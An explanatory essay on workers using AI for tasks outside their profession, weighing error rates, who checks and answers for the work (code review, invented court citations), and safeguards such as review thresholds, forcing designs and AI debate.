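Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst uses an AI for 100 analyses a year. The AI gets 10% of them wrong and the analyst catches 80% of the errors, so two get through. The company then buys a better AI that gets only 4% wrong, and marketers use it for 300 analyses a year. They catch 40% of the errors, so about seven get through (300 × 0.04 × 0.60 = 7.2), even though the new AI's error rate is less than half the old one's.

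For the number of errors to fall back to two, the AI's error rate *e* would have to be about 1.1% (300 × *e* × 0.60 = 2). Reaching two errors through better checking instead would be hard, because at a 4% error rate the marketers would have to catch 83% of the errors, more than the analyst did.

Most of the increase in errors comes from running more analyses. The analyst let through two errors per 100 analyses and the marketers 2.4, so each report is only slightly less reliable than before. If the company cares about the share of its reports that are wrong, an error rate of 3.3% would be enough to match the analyst. If the extra 200 analyses replace guesses by the marketers, reports that are right 97.6% of the time are a large improvement, even though the total number of errors rises.

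The assumed detection rates also matter, and they differ from each other more than the rates Gaube and colleagues measured. The table compares the two sets.

| Reviewer | Analyses | AI's error rate | Detection rate | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst, older AI | 100 | 10% | 80% | 2.0 |
| Analyst, better AI | 100 | 4% | 80% | 0.8 |
| Marketers, better AI | 300 | 4% | 40% | 7.2 |
| Analyst, older AI, radiologists' detection rate | 100 | 10% | 50% | 5.0 |
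| Marketers, better AI, other doctors' detection rate | 300 | 4% | 38% | 7.4 |

At the doctors' detection rates, the AI's error rate needs to fall only to about 2.7% for the marketers to match the analyst's total. The case against cross-role work is therefore much weaker if the gap between insiders and outsiders in office work is as small as it was among the doctors. The gap could also be smaller than it once was if the analyst is out of practice, as the paradox of supervision suggests.

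But both sets of figures assume that people will catch the same share of errors when the AI improves. A better AI may first stop making the mistakes that are easy to see. Suppose half of the 12 errors in the marketers' 300 analyses are numbers that look wrong, of which they catch 80%, and half are skewed comparisons, of which they catch none. Overall, they catch 40%. If a new model halves both kinds of error, 3.6 errors get through. If it instead removes all the numbers that look wrong and none of the skewed comparisons, the total number of errors also halves, but six get through.

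People may also check less when they rarely find errors, as the accountants did with their nearly flawless software. If the marketers caught only 10% of the errors, the AI's error rate would have to fall to about 0.7% for their total to match the analyst's.

### When the AI makes fewer errors than the specialist

The analyst in this calculation reviews an AI's work, but many companies are moving from analysts who worked by hand and also made mistakes. If an analyst working alone leaves a serious error in 5% of analyses, marketers who leave one in 2.4% of theirs already do better. With an AI that gets 1% of analyses wrong, the marketers would do better still, even if they checked nothing.

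The average participant in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment scored about two-thirds of a point less than ChatGPT alone, so people would have done slightly better on average by copying every answer. Slightly more than half beat ChatGPT's average, but they had no reliable way of knowing that they had. Shaw and Nave also accept that deferring to a more accurate system can be the best choice.

AI can also make some of the judgements that used to require a specialist. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared language models with experts on research papers about how microbes might cause cancer. The models rated the strength of the evidence much as the experts did, and their longer answers captured most of the important points that three experts made between them. If this holds for data analysis, a marketer's AI could recognise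 a skewed comparison as well as an analyst would, provided it had been told who got the email.

This is probably the best argument against worrying about outsiders' weak checking, and it gets stronger as models improve. But an average error rate doesn't show where the errors fall. GPT-4 was good at designing shoes and bad at choosing between brands, and the consultants couldn't easily tell in advance which it would do well. An outsider with a new kind of question has the same difficulty, even if the AI is right 99% of the time on the usual ones.

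The models' errors may also resemble each other more than people's do. When listing a paper's limitations, experts tended to raise different points, while the models' lists overlapped much more. If five analysts each choose how to measure the effect of a discount, one bad choice may stand out because its result differs from the other four. But if five marketers ask the same model, they may all get the same bad comparison, and their agreement will seem to confirm it.

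## Who checks the work and who answers for it

Someone other than the marketer could usually catch a skewed comparison. A manager might question the chart, or an analyst might see it before the company pays for more discounts. When people take on tasks from other professions, specialists often end up checking the results, even if nobody planned for this or gave them time.

*AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (Ranganathan and Ye, 2026) describes workers taking on tasks from other professions at a US technology company with about 200 employees. Between April and December 2025, Ranganathan and Ye observed staff two days a week, followed internal message channels and held more than 40 interviews. The company offered AI subscriptions but did not require anyone to use them. Product managers and designers began to write code, and researchers took on engineering tasks.

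Engineers then spent more time reviewing, correcting and guiding their colleagues' work. The full article, which the American Association for Physician Leadership reprinted, describes engineers coaching colleagues who were "vibe-coding", or having an AI write code from a plain description. Engineers also finished code these colleagues had left incomplete. They often helped through Slack messages or short conversations at a desk, so a manager would probably see the designer's new feature but not the time the engineer spent repairing it.

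The research is still in progress, and Ranganathan and Ye don't report how many hours the engineers spent on this. The company also gained, since employees took on work that might otherwise have justified hiring more people. The study shows who did the extra checking, but not whether it took more time than the designers and product managers saved.

### One piece of code from prompt to release

Suppose a designer asks an AI agent to build a page where customers can save their delivery address. The page works, but it looks up each address by a customer number in the web link, so anyone who changes the number can see another customer's address.

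The table shows the steps this code goes through before customers use it. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can comment on and approve before it becomes part of the product.

| Stage | A check that could catch the leak | How people skip it or leave it to others |
|---|---|---|
| Request | An engineer warns that addresses need protection | The designer can build the page without an engineer, so doesn't ask one |
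| Agent's code | The designer tries to see one customer's address from another's account | The designer tests one account, and it works |
| Pull request | The designer explains the change and how they tested it | The designer leaves the testing to the reviewer |
| AI review | A review program flags the missing protection | The designer tells the agent to fix it and doesn't check the result |
| Human review | An engineer reads how the page finds an address | The engineer approves it after a glance, or the company lets an AI approve it |
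| Release | A security specialist tests the page | Everyone assumes that the review covered security |
| After release | A customer reports the leak | Nobody notices until someone misuses it |

Even with seven chances to catch a fault, people may miss it because each can reasonably expect someone else to catch it. The designer knows that an engineer will review the code, and the engineer may assume that the designer has tested it. A developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) complains about junior engineers who use AI to produce "giant, untested PRs" (pull requests) and expect reviewers to handle the rest.

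Reviewers may also hand part of their work to AI. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed had used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review. This could help an engineer find a leak in a designer's code faster. But if the designer's agent and the engineer's assistant run on the same model, both may miss it.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) examined code review in open-source projects, where anyone can propose changes. Reviewers approved AI-assisted changes from contributors with little ownership of the code faster, and with less scrutiny, than AI-assisted changes from core members. Without AI, outsiders' changes took longer. The AI-assisted changes may have been simpler, and these contributors were outsiders to the project, not necessarily to programming. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that reviewers automatically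 look more closely when the author knows less.

If the leak reaches customers, an engineer on call may have to repair code that nobody at the company has read closely. By then, the designer may have forgotten what they asked the agent to do. *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) describes on-call engineers debugging systems released by teams that never fully understood the logic.

### When output doubles

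*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens to review when a company produces much more code. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

The company reached its goal after ten months. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

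| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A review by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| A review by an AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |

The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. If the share without human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, the number without human review rose about ninefold. The number with a written comment also rose, by about two-thirds. Human reviewers were therefore doing more work while covering a smaller share of the code.

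About half of all pull requests got a human approval without a comment, both before and after. A silent approval can mean the reviewer read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, or barely looked at it. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. This suggests reviewers had a fixed amount of time for careful reading, though the data don't include review times.

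The share of changes that undid earlier ones did not rise, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after an AI-written change. This is decent evidence that AI review replaced human review without a sudden rise in obvious faults, but weaker evidence about faults like the address leak, which nobody would fix until someone noticed it. He and colleagues also point out that these measures miss long-term problems, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

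The company is well suited to studying volume but not cross-role work, since most of the 802 people were engineers. The closest to outsiders were 42 managers. Adopting AI raised their output by about 86%, compared with 27–42% for engineers at different levels, and He and colleagues think AI let managers who had written little code contribute more. Many engineering managers used to be engineers, so they probably needed less help than a designer would. The researchers don't report whether managers' code took longer to review.

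AI-written code was about as likely to get a human review as other code by the same author in the same month, so reviewers did not seem to neglect it in particular. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found something similar in open-source projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that did, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. Review rates were much lower, at times below 30%, for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators" (presumably because they run many agents at once), though their rate had been only about 50% before such agents existed. A few very productive people may therefore account for much of the unreviewed code.

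### When specialists enter late

An engineer who reviews the address page can still reject it, but specialists have less influence if they first see the work after a client or manager has agreed to it.

VU Amsterdam's *What is the impact of generative AI on the creative sector?* (2026) describes a year-long study of advertising work at the Dutch media company RTL Nederland. Ella Hafermalz, Marleen Huysman and Jana Retkowsky observed and interviewed staff and analysed 207 AI-made images. The Irish Times explains that a senior creative used to show clients rough concepts, and graphic designers, photographers and others then helped develop the chosen one. With the image generator Midjourney, the senior creative could present a polished image at the start, and the others then had to carry out an idea they had not helped shape.

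Clients tended to treat the polished image as the expected result, which the researchers call "early aesthetic closure". People feel free to suggest changes to a rough sketch because it is obviously unfinished. If the client has fallen in love with a sunset scene that the photographer cannot shoot within the budget, the photographer can only disappoint them. De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Innovating with Generative AI* that fluent AI output can make people overrate an idea.

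The senior creatives enjoyed being able to visualise their own ideas, and Retkowsky told The Irish Times that they were not deliberately encroaching on anyone. Colleagues found it awkward to raise the subject, but raising it could lead to ways of working that kept everyone involved. The study covered one department and doesn't show whether the finished adverts got worse.

Consulting a specialist late can also mean missing the chance to prevent a problem that nobody can fully repair. If the marketer had asked the analyst before sending the discount email, the analyst could have suggested withholding it from 1,000 randomly chosen people on the mailing list. The shop could then have compared two groups that were alike apart from the email. Once everyone on the list has received it, an analyst reviewing the marketer's chart can still look at how the groups behaved in earlier months, but that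 is a less reliable way to estimate the discount's effect.

The forthcoming research on video games companies may show whether artists and programmers have the same problem. Damian Grimshaw of King's College London, a co-author, told The Irish Times that this overlap between professions matters as much as AI's effect on junior and senior workers.

### Who answers for invented court cases

Court filings show more clearly than office work who bears the consequences of an unchecked AI error. Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier cases, and language models sometimes invent these citations. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) counts 2,203 cases in one such tracker, 1,264 of them from 2026.

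People who represent themselves are outsiders doing a lawyer's work. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 885 US entries for them in Charlotin's database in October 2026, compared with 587 for lawyers. Entries for lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

These counts show that legal training doesn't reliably prevent people from citing invented cases, even though anyone with access to a legal database can look up whether a case exists. Checking whether a real case supports the argument is harder and takes more legal knowledge. The counts can't show which group checks AI better, because nobody knows how many people in each group used AI or how many invented citations went unnoticed.

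Self-represented people often can't do even the easy check. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) notes that they have no access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases. Many also have no lawyer to do the work for them. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted in Willison (2025), points out that most people in the United States can't afford one. Without AI, these people may have done the work alone or given up rather than asked a specialist.

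Courts usually treat self-represented people more gently than lawyers. In the database entries from spring 2026, they mostly received warnings, although an Oregon court dismissed one person's case because of invented citations. When Bloomberg Government published *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, courts had imposed monetary sanctions on at least 24 self-represented people in the United States. Vaquill later found a dollar figure above $1 in 158 of the 587 entries for lawyers, with a median of $3,000. These amounts include both fines and payments of the other side's legal fees. The difference is large, although an exact comparison would require another 2026 count.

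Courts sanction whoever signed a legal filing, even if someone else used the AI. In *Garner v. Kadince* (2025), a Utah Court of Appeals case, an unlicensed law clerk had drafted a petition with ChatGPT, and the lawyer Richard Bednar signed it without checking the citations. He had wrongly trusted that someone else had checked them, according to KSL's *Utah attorneys sanctioned by appeals court for using AI*. The court ordered Bednar to pay the other side's legal fees and give $1,000 to a legal charity, and the lawyers to refund their client. The firm dismissed the clerk, according to TechSpot's *Another lawyer punished for citing ChatGPT-created nonexistent cases*.

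People who sign a document are also responsible for checking it when they had no part in writing it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming's *Order on Sanctions and Other Disciplinary Action* (2025) concerns three lawyers who signed a filing in which eight of the nine cited cases did not exist. One had written it with his firm's own AI tool, and the other two had not read it. The judge called a signer's duty to check a "nondelegable responsibility". Bloomberg Government's *Morgan & Morgan Lawyers Fined for ‘Hallucinated’ AI Citations* reports that he fined the drafter $3,000 and the others $1,000 each but did not sanction the firm. The judge also observed that the invented citations looked wrong because they lacked page references and full dates. A lawyer who had read the filing could have become suspicious without knowing that AI was involved.

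Responsibility of this kind gives lawyers a reason to check, but perhaps not a strong enough one. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) found that federal courts had fined individual lawyers between $250 and $7,500, applied the rules inconsistently and failed to deter others. Small fines may not work because the expected fine can be very low. If an unchecked filing had a 1% chance of leading to a $3,000 fine (the 1% is made up for illustration), the expected fine would be $30, much less than an hour of a lawyer's time costs. Damage to a lawyer's reputation or licence could easily cost more. The rising number of cases doesn't prove that sanctions have no effect, because lawyers use AI far more than they did in 2023 and there might have been even more cases without sanctions.

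### Work that nobody signs

Most cross-role work has no equivalent of the lawyer's signature. For example, no rule requires a particular person to take responsibility for the marketer's chart before the company doubles its discount budget.

| Work | Who must stand behind it | Who is likely to find an error | Who pays for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law firm's court filing | The lawyers who sign | The other side or the judge | The signers and perhaps the client |
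| A self-represented person's filing | The same person | The other side or the judge | The same person |
| A designer's code | Whoever the company chooses, if anyone | A reviewer, a user or an engineer on call | The company, and whoever repairs it |
| A marketer's analysis | Usually nobody in particular | Possibly nobody | The company |

A licensed signatory knows in advance that they will answer for the work and can lose the right to practise. That gives them a reason and the authority to refuse a draft they don't understand. The company's analyst may have neither, particularly if the marketer shows them the chart an hour before a meeting. If the discount fails, the marketer can say the AI did the analysis, the manager can say the marketer presented it, and the analyst may never have seen it.

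Some programmers take personal responsibility for the AI's code even though no professional licence requires it. Armin Ronacher, one of the developers in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, still reviews every line and accepts responsibility for how the code runs. Another says they don't read much code any more, so a company that relies on personal habits can't expect every programmer to check the AI's work.

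A signature doesn't guarantee that anyone checked the work, as the two Wyoming lawyers showed. Requiring one also tends to send outsiders' work back to the specialist. A paralegal can draft ten times as many documents with AI, but a lawyer must still read each one before signing, just as engineers have to review the designers' code. If the lawyer's time doesn't grow with the number of drafts, signing becomes the silent approval that He and colleagues observed.

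Courts have a second protection that offices mostly lack, which is that opposing lawyers are paid to look for weaknesses in each other's work. In both the Utah and Wyoming cases, the opposing lawyers were the first to notice the invented citations. The Utah court objected that neither opponents nor judges should have to verify every citation, but the opposing lawyers at least had a reason to. In the marketer's meeting, everyone may want the discount to have worked, which would leave no one with a reason to check. This is probably one reason there are thousands of recorded cases of AI errors in court filings and no similar list for marketing reports.

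### The case for skipping the queue

Cross-role work can also improve collaboration. A designer who brings engineers a working page instead of a written description gives them something to try out, which may reveal a misunderstanding in minutes. People who have attempted a task may also ask the specialist better questions. Employees in Ranganathan and Ye's study valued depending less on others. The Irish Times mentions that people save time when they don't have to track down an expert, though the culture may become less collaborative as a result.

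The time saved by shortening a queue can be surprisingly large. In a standard model in which requests arrive at random and vary in length, the average wait is:

*average wait = average job length × u / (1 − u)*

*u* is the share of the specialist's time that is taken. If an analyst is busy 90% of the time and jobs take half a day on average, a request waits 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 4.5 days before the analyst starts it. If marketers do a third of these jobs themselves, the analyst is busy only 60% of the time and the wait falls to 0.75 days. Everyone who still needs the analyst waits less, including people who never use AI.

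The analyst then has to check the marketers' work. If checking takes half as long as doing the job, the analyst is busy 75% of the time and the wait is a little over a day, still far better than 4.5 days. But AI makes analyses easier to run, so marketers may run more of them. If they run three times as many as they took over, and the analyst checks them all, the analyst's total work takes 105% of the available time and the queue grows without limit. The analyst must then skip some checks, check less carefully or work longer hours. Cross-role work therefore shortens queues only if checking it takes less of the specialist's time than it saves.

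Neither of the main workplace studies shows which of these is more common. Ranganathan and Ye saw the informal help but did not publish the hours spent on it, while He and colleagues counted reviews but not conversations at someone's desk. The best test would allow randomly chosen teams to take on other professions' tasks with AI. For each piece of work, researchers would record who made it, how long the maker and every helper spent on it, how long it took from request to release, and what went wrong over the next several months. They would also have to ask whether anyone would have done the work otherwise, since a useful page that no engineer had time to build is a gain even if it needs a lot of checking.

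The most important missing number is how many hours the specialist spends checking and repairing the work. Suppose a designer spends three hours on a page that an engineer would have built in six. The company saves an hour if the engineer then spends two hours checking and repairing it, but loses an hour if the engineer spends four, even though the designer's own record shows a page finished in half the time.

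## Which safeguards preserve skill and sound checking

An engineer who spends four hours repairing a designer's page has less time for other work. Companies can save specialists time by helping people hand in better work, or by sending specialists only the work that most needs their attention. They can also try to keep specialists in practice. Researchers have tested some of these safeguards by measuring whether people caught more errors or knew more afterwards, but others are only recommendations.

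| Safeguard | Measured effect on errors or skill |
|---|---|
| Regular practice without AI | Recommended, no direct test |
| Attempting the task before asking AI | More engagement in one trial, which did not measure skill |
| A tutoring mode that gives hints | No harm to learning, but no gain over practising alone |
| Making people answer, click or wait before they see AI's suggestion | Fewer wrong suggestions accepted in one experiment, no benefit in another |
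| Questions about an AI's plan | No clear benefit |
| Specialist review based on knowledge distance and stakes | Recommended, no direct test |
| Warnings that AI makes mistakes | No benefit in a randomised trial |
| A debate between two models | Large gains on reading questions |
| Human oversight under EU law | Not yet in force |

### Practice, first attempts and tutoring

Bainbridge suggested in 1983 that control-room operators run the process by hand for a short part of each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. An analyst could likewise do some analyses without AI.

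How much this helps depends on which analyses the analyst still does by hand. Suppose there are 40 a quarter. In the earlier model of skill, an analyst who does eight chosen at random and ignores the rest settles at 20 points out of 100. If those eight are the difficult ones that supply 60% of the learning, skill settles at 60. If the analyst also checks the AI's work on the other 32, and checking teaches 40% as much as doing, skill settles at 76. At two hours each, the eight analyses take 16 hours of work a quarter.

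The colonoscopy studies come closest to testing whether working without AI part of the time preserves skill, because the doctors in Poland and Japan did so. The Polish doctors' detection rate without AI still fell, while the Japanese doctors' rate did not. Neither study included doctors who always used AI, so the studies can't show whether working without it protected anyone's skill.

Practice of this kind doesn't help the marketer, who has no skill in data analysis to maintain. The usual advice for outsiders is to attempt the task before asking the AI, which makes them recall what they know and gives them something to compare with the answer. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), students engaged nine times as much when they reflected on their own reply next to the AI's suggestion as when they reflected on a whole session. They also tended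 to combine the two replies instead of copying the AI's. The trial measured engagement, so it doesn't show that they became more skilled.

A worker's own attempt also reveals the AI's mistake only if the two answers differ. A marketer who tried the discount email analysis alone would probably compare the people who got the email with everyone else, as the agent did. The two results would agree, and the marketer would trust the wrong answer more than before.

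Procedures that put human thinking first can also make the work worse. *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI* (Sankaran and Banerjee, 2026) summarises a field experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. Some worked in pairs, discussing a document aloud before Microsoft's Copilot drafted it from the transcript. These pairs scored about five points lower on a 22-point scale and had much lower odds of producing a document at all. The sessions' timing, uneven drop-out and a grading method sensitive to length may explain part of the difference.

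Tutoring modes have better evidence. In Bastani and colleagues' trial, high school students who used one avoided the harm that the ordinary chatbot caused. These modes are easier to justify for trainee analysts, whose job includes learning, than for a marketer with a deadline.

### Designs that interrupt acceptance

Software can also make people stop before they accept an answer, a design researchers call a cognitive forcing function. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) ran the best-known test, reported in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. The analysis covered 199 people, each of whom tried two designs.

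The ordinary designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one also showed the AI's confidence. The forcing designs made people click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first and then decide whether to change it. The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient to replace.

| Questions | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
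|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (implied by the other rows) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% of the time with the forcing designs, which made them answer first, click or wait. People without AI still did much better on those questions. Answering first did not work detectably better than clicking or waiting, so the benefit may come from any interruption.

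The forcing designs did not improve accuracy overall. The figures imply that they raised it by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right, though the 5 is a rough estimate from rounded averages. If these effects hold elsewhere, forcing raises overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. With an AI that is wrong 4% of the time, it would lower accuracy by about 4 points. The overall effect is likely to get worse as AI improves. A company might still use forcing, accepting more small mistakes to avoid one very expensive one.

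Users are also poor judges of these designs. The more people liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. A company that chooses its software by staff preference could therefore pick the version that misleads staff most.

Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who enjoy effortful thinking less, presumably the ones who most need the interruption.

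In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied tasks closer to current office work. Their 214 participants reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before deciding whether a draft was ready, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to predict what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

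The researchers conclude that the questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. The group that got those questions accepted significantly fewer faulty drafts than the group that predicted changes, but neither group differed significantly from people who got no questions. Participants found the predictions more helpful.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, makes the result harder to interpret. In that analysis, people who examined assumptions had about half the control group's odds of making an accurate judgement. The order of the four groups was also exactly reversed, and accuracy on tasks with errors was higher, whereas the raw data showed it was lower. One of the two analyses may have its scoring backwards. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is no reason to add such questions to a product.

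Making the check easier may work better than adding a pause. *AI Watchdog* reports that across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than solving the problem alone. It also cites research in which people could verify and steer a data analysis better when the AI split it into editable goals and assumptions. The marketer's agent could show the line "compare people who got the email with all other customers" before running anything. The marketer could then object, though only an analyst is likely to see the problem.

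### Matching review to distance and stakes

A company can't send everything to a specialist, so it needs a rule for choosing. One reasonable rule is to ask for a specialist's review if:

*e × (1 − d_o) × d_s × L > k*

- *e* is the share of results that the AI gets wrong.
- *d_o* is the share of those errors that the person doing the task catches.
- *d_s* is the share of the remaining errors that the specialist would catch.
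- *L* is the cost of an error, and *k* is the cost of the review.

Greater knowledge distance probably lowers *d_o*, because a distant outsider catches fewer errors, and higher stakes raise *L*. Suppose the AI gets 4% of analyses wrong, the analyst would catch 80% of the errors the outsider misses, and a review takes two hours at $50 an hour. For the marketer, who catches 40% of the AI's errors, a review is worth its cost when an error would cost more than $100 / (0.04 × 0.60 × 0.80), or about $5,200. All the figures in the table are invented.

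| Person using AI for data analysis | Errors they catch | Review if an error would cost more than | The same, if the AI is wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant (adjacent) | 60% | $7,800 | $31,000 |
| Marketer | 40% | $5,200 | $21,000 |
| Graphic designer (distant) | 10% | $3,500 | $14,000 |

Distance changes the threshold by a factor of about two here, whereas the cost of an error can range from $100 to $100,000. A company that can estimate only one of them should therefore estimate the cost of an error. Distance matters more if outsiders also get worse results from the AI because they leave out information it needs. For example, if the designer's analyses were wrong 12% of the time, the threshold would drop to about $1,200.

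The online shop could turn this into a short policy:

1. A specialist reviews the work before anyone acts on it if an error could cost more than $5,000, would be hard to undo or could expose customers' data.
2. For people from distant fields, the limit is $1,000.
3. Everything else goes ahead without review, but the specialist checks 20 randomly chosen pieces a year.

Under this policy, the marketer can choose between two subject lines without asking anyone. If the chart would lead the shop to spend $20,000 on more discounts, the analyst reviews the chart first. The graphic designer who analyses sales needs a review for a $3,000 decision that the marketer could make alone. An engineer reviews the designer's address page whatever it cost to build, because a fault could reveal where customers live.

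Suppose marketers run 300 analyses a year. An error would cost $20,000 in each of 30 analyses and $500 in each of the other 270. Without review, undetected errors would cost an expected $14,400 a year in the first group and $3,240 in the second. Reviewing the first group would cost $3,000 and prevent about $11,500 of losses. Reviewing the second would cost $27,000 and prevent about $2,600.

The random checks show whether the assumptions are badly wrong. If 2.4% of the marketers' analyses contain an undetected error, as assumed here, 20 checks will probably find none. If the true share is 20%, the analyst will typically find three or four and know that the limits need to change.

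The rule still depends on someone noticing when the stakes are high. A marketer who thinks a chart is for a meeting may not realise that the finance department will use it to set next year's budget. Reviews can also come too late, since the analyst had to suggest a proper comparison before the email went out. If too much work qualifies for review, the analyst will start approving it after a glance, so the company has to set aside time for reviews. The engineers in Ranganathan and Ye's study did such reviews informally, on top of their own work.

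A rule that applies only to work done with AI would be easy to avoid. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (Xia, Constantinides and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 19 knowledge workers in late 2024 and early 2025. Some saw their ability to remove signs of AI from their work as proof of expertise. Hiding their AI use also gave colleagues fewer chances to learn from it. The shop's policy avoids the problem because it depends on who did the work and what it could cost, which are harder to hide.

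An alternative is to let workers sort their own tasks. Tsim and Gutoreva (2026), in *SCAN*, propose four categories:

- **Substitute:** AI does a task that the worker couldn't do even with a knowledgeable person's help.
- **Complement:** the worker could do and check the task alone but may delegate it.
- **Aid:** the worker knows part of what the task needs, and AI supplies the rest.
- **Non-negotiable:** the task needs another person's judgement, accountability or mentoring.

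The categories help in discussing what a trainee should practise. Their weakness as a safeguard is that workers must already know the limits of their own knowledge to use them. The marketer would probably put the email analysis under "Complement", because comparing two groups of customers looks simple.

Sankaran and Banerjee also recommend passing work to colleagues with matching expertise, recording who accepted it, and holding back new AI output until someone has reviewed the last batch. Their ideas come from a pilot at Microsoft in which 12 AI researchers in three teams had 100 minutes to produce a paper. Observers logged 33 uses of AI but could record what the team decided about the output in only six, though the teams may have evaluated the rest without the observers recording it. Two teams wrote that they had "plowed ahead instead of vetting", and one stopped using AI to design its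 experiment.

The pilot had no comparison group, so these remain proposals. The closest tested measure that Sankaran and Banerjee cite is asking a colleague for a second opinion in selected cases, which can reduce overreliance on AI. This suggests that specialist review could help too, but it doesn't show how to choose which cases to review.

### Training people to judge unfamiliar work

General warnings about AI seem to do little. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which the warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not work. In another study it cites, an intervention lowered people's trust in AI as a source but did not reduce the influence of false AI-generated information on their reasoning, so people can agree that AI is unreliable and still believe what it tells them.

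Prompting lessons did not keep BCG's consultants from accepting GPT-4's wrong recommendation either. These results make sense if what workers lack is knowledge of the subject. For example, a marketer who knows that language models invent things still doesn't know what makes a comparison fair.

Training could instead teach a few questions from the specialist's field. When someone claims that an email, advert or discount worked, the marketer could ask who received it and how those people behaved beforehand. An analyst could teach this in two hours, using old analyses with planted errors and telling people immediately which errors they missed. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected about twice as many wrong answers when they got immediate feedback and a small reward, which is mildly encouraging.

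Nobody seems to have measured whether such a course improves checking at work, but even a small improvement could cover its cost. If the AI gets 4% of the marketers' 300 analyses a year wrong and training raises the share they catch from 40% to 50%, they catch 1.2 more errors a year. At $1,000 per error, that saves $1,200. Training ten marketers for two hours costs $1,000 in their time, so the course roughly covers its cost in the first year if they remember what they learned.

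Safeguards might also target working habits. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a study of 77 people using a language model that gave them plausible but false information. The least reliant participants read the task carefully, while the most reliant often skipped the initial reading and copied whole paragraphs. The study only observed these habits, so teaching people the habits of the least reliant participants might not make them more careful.

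### Using a second AI to check the first

The marketer could also ask another model to criticise the agent's analysis. This could work because checking a specific criticism is often easier than finding the fault. The second model might suggest looking at how both groups behaved in the previous quarter, a test the marketer would not have thought of but can ask for and understand.

In a debate, two AI models defend opposite answers and a person judges between them. For example, one model might argue that a discount kept customers, and the other that those customers would have stayed anyway. Because each model tries to expose the other's mistakes, the judge needs to know less than someone who works out the answer alone. The method assumes that false claims are easier to attack than to defend.

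Early experiments supported both ideas. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues let people without specialist knowledge question an unreliable chatbot about difficult multiple-choice problems. These participants did substantially better than either the chatbot alone or people without it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate.

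The debaters in the second experiment could quote the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. An office dispute may have no such text. If neither model has information about who got the discount email, their debate can't cover it, and the marketer will hear a polished argument about something less important. The company should therefore give the critic the mailing list and the original question as well as the finished chart.

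Evidence that seems to support an answer can mislead even professionals. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model that cited sources. They rated whether each source supported the model's answer.

| When the physician and the model disagreed | No source rated as supporting | At least one source rated as supporting |
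|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: physician adopted the right answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician right, model wrong: physician kept the right answer | 92% | 35% |

If citations caused the whole difference, they would help on balance as long as the model were right in more than about 57% of these disagreements. They may not have caused all of it, because the physicians rated the sources themselves, and someone already persuaded by an answer may judge its sources more generously. Still, the physicians had years of training to help them read these sources, and many gave up a correct answer. A marketer reading a statistics paper that the AI cites is much less likely to notice that it doesn't support the claim.

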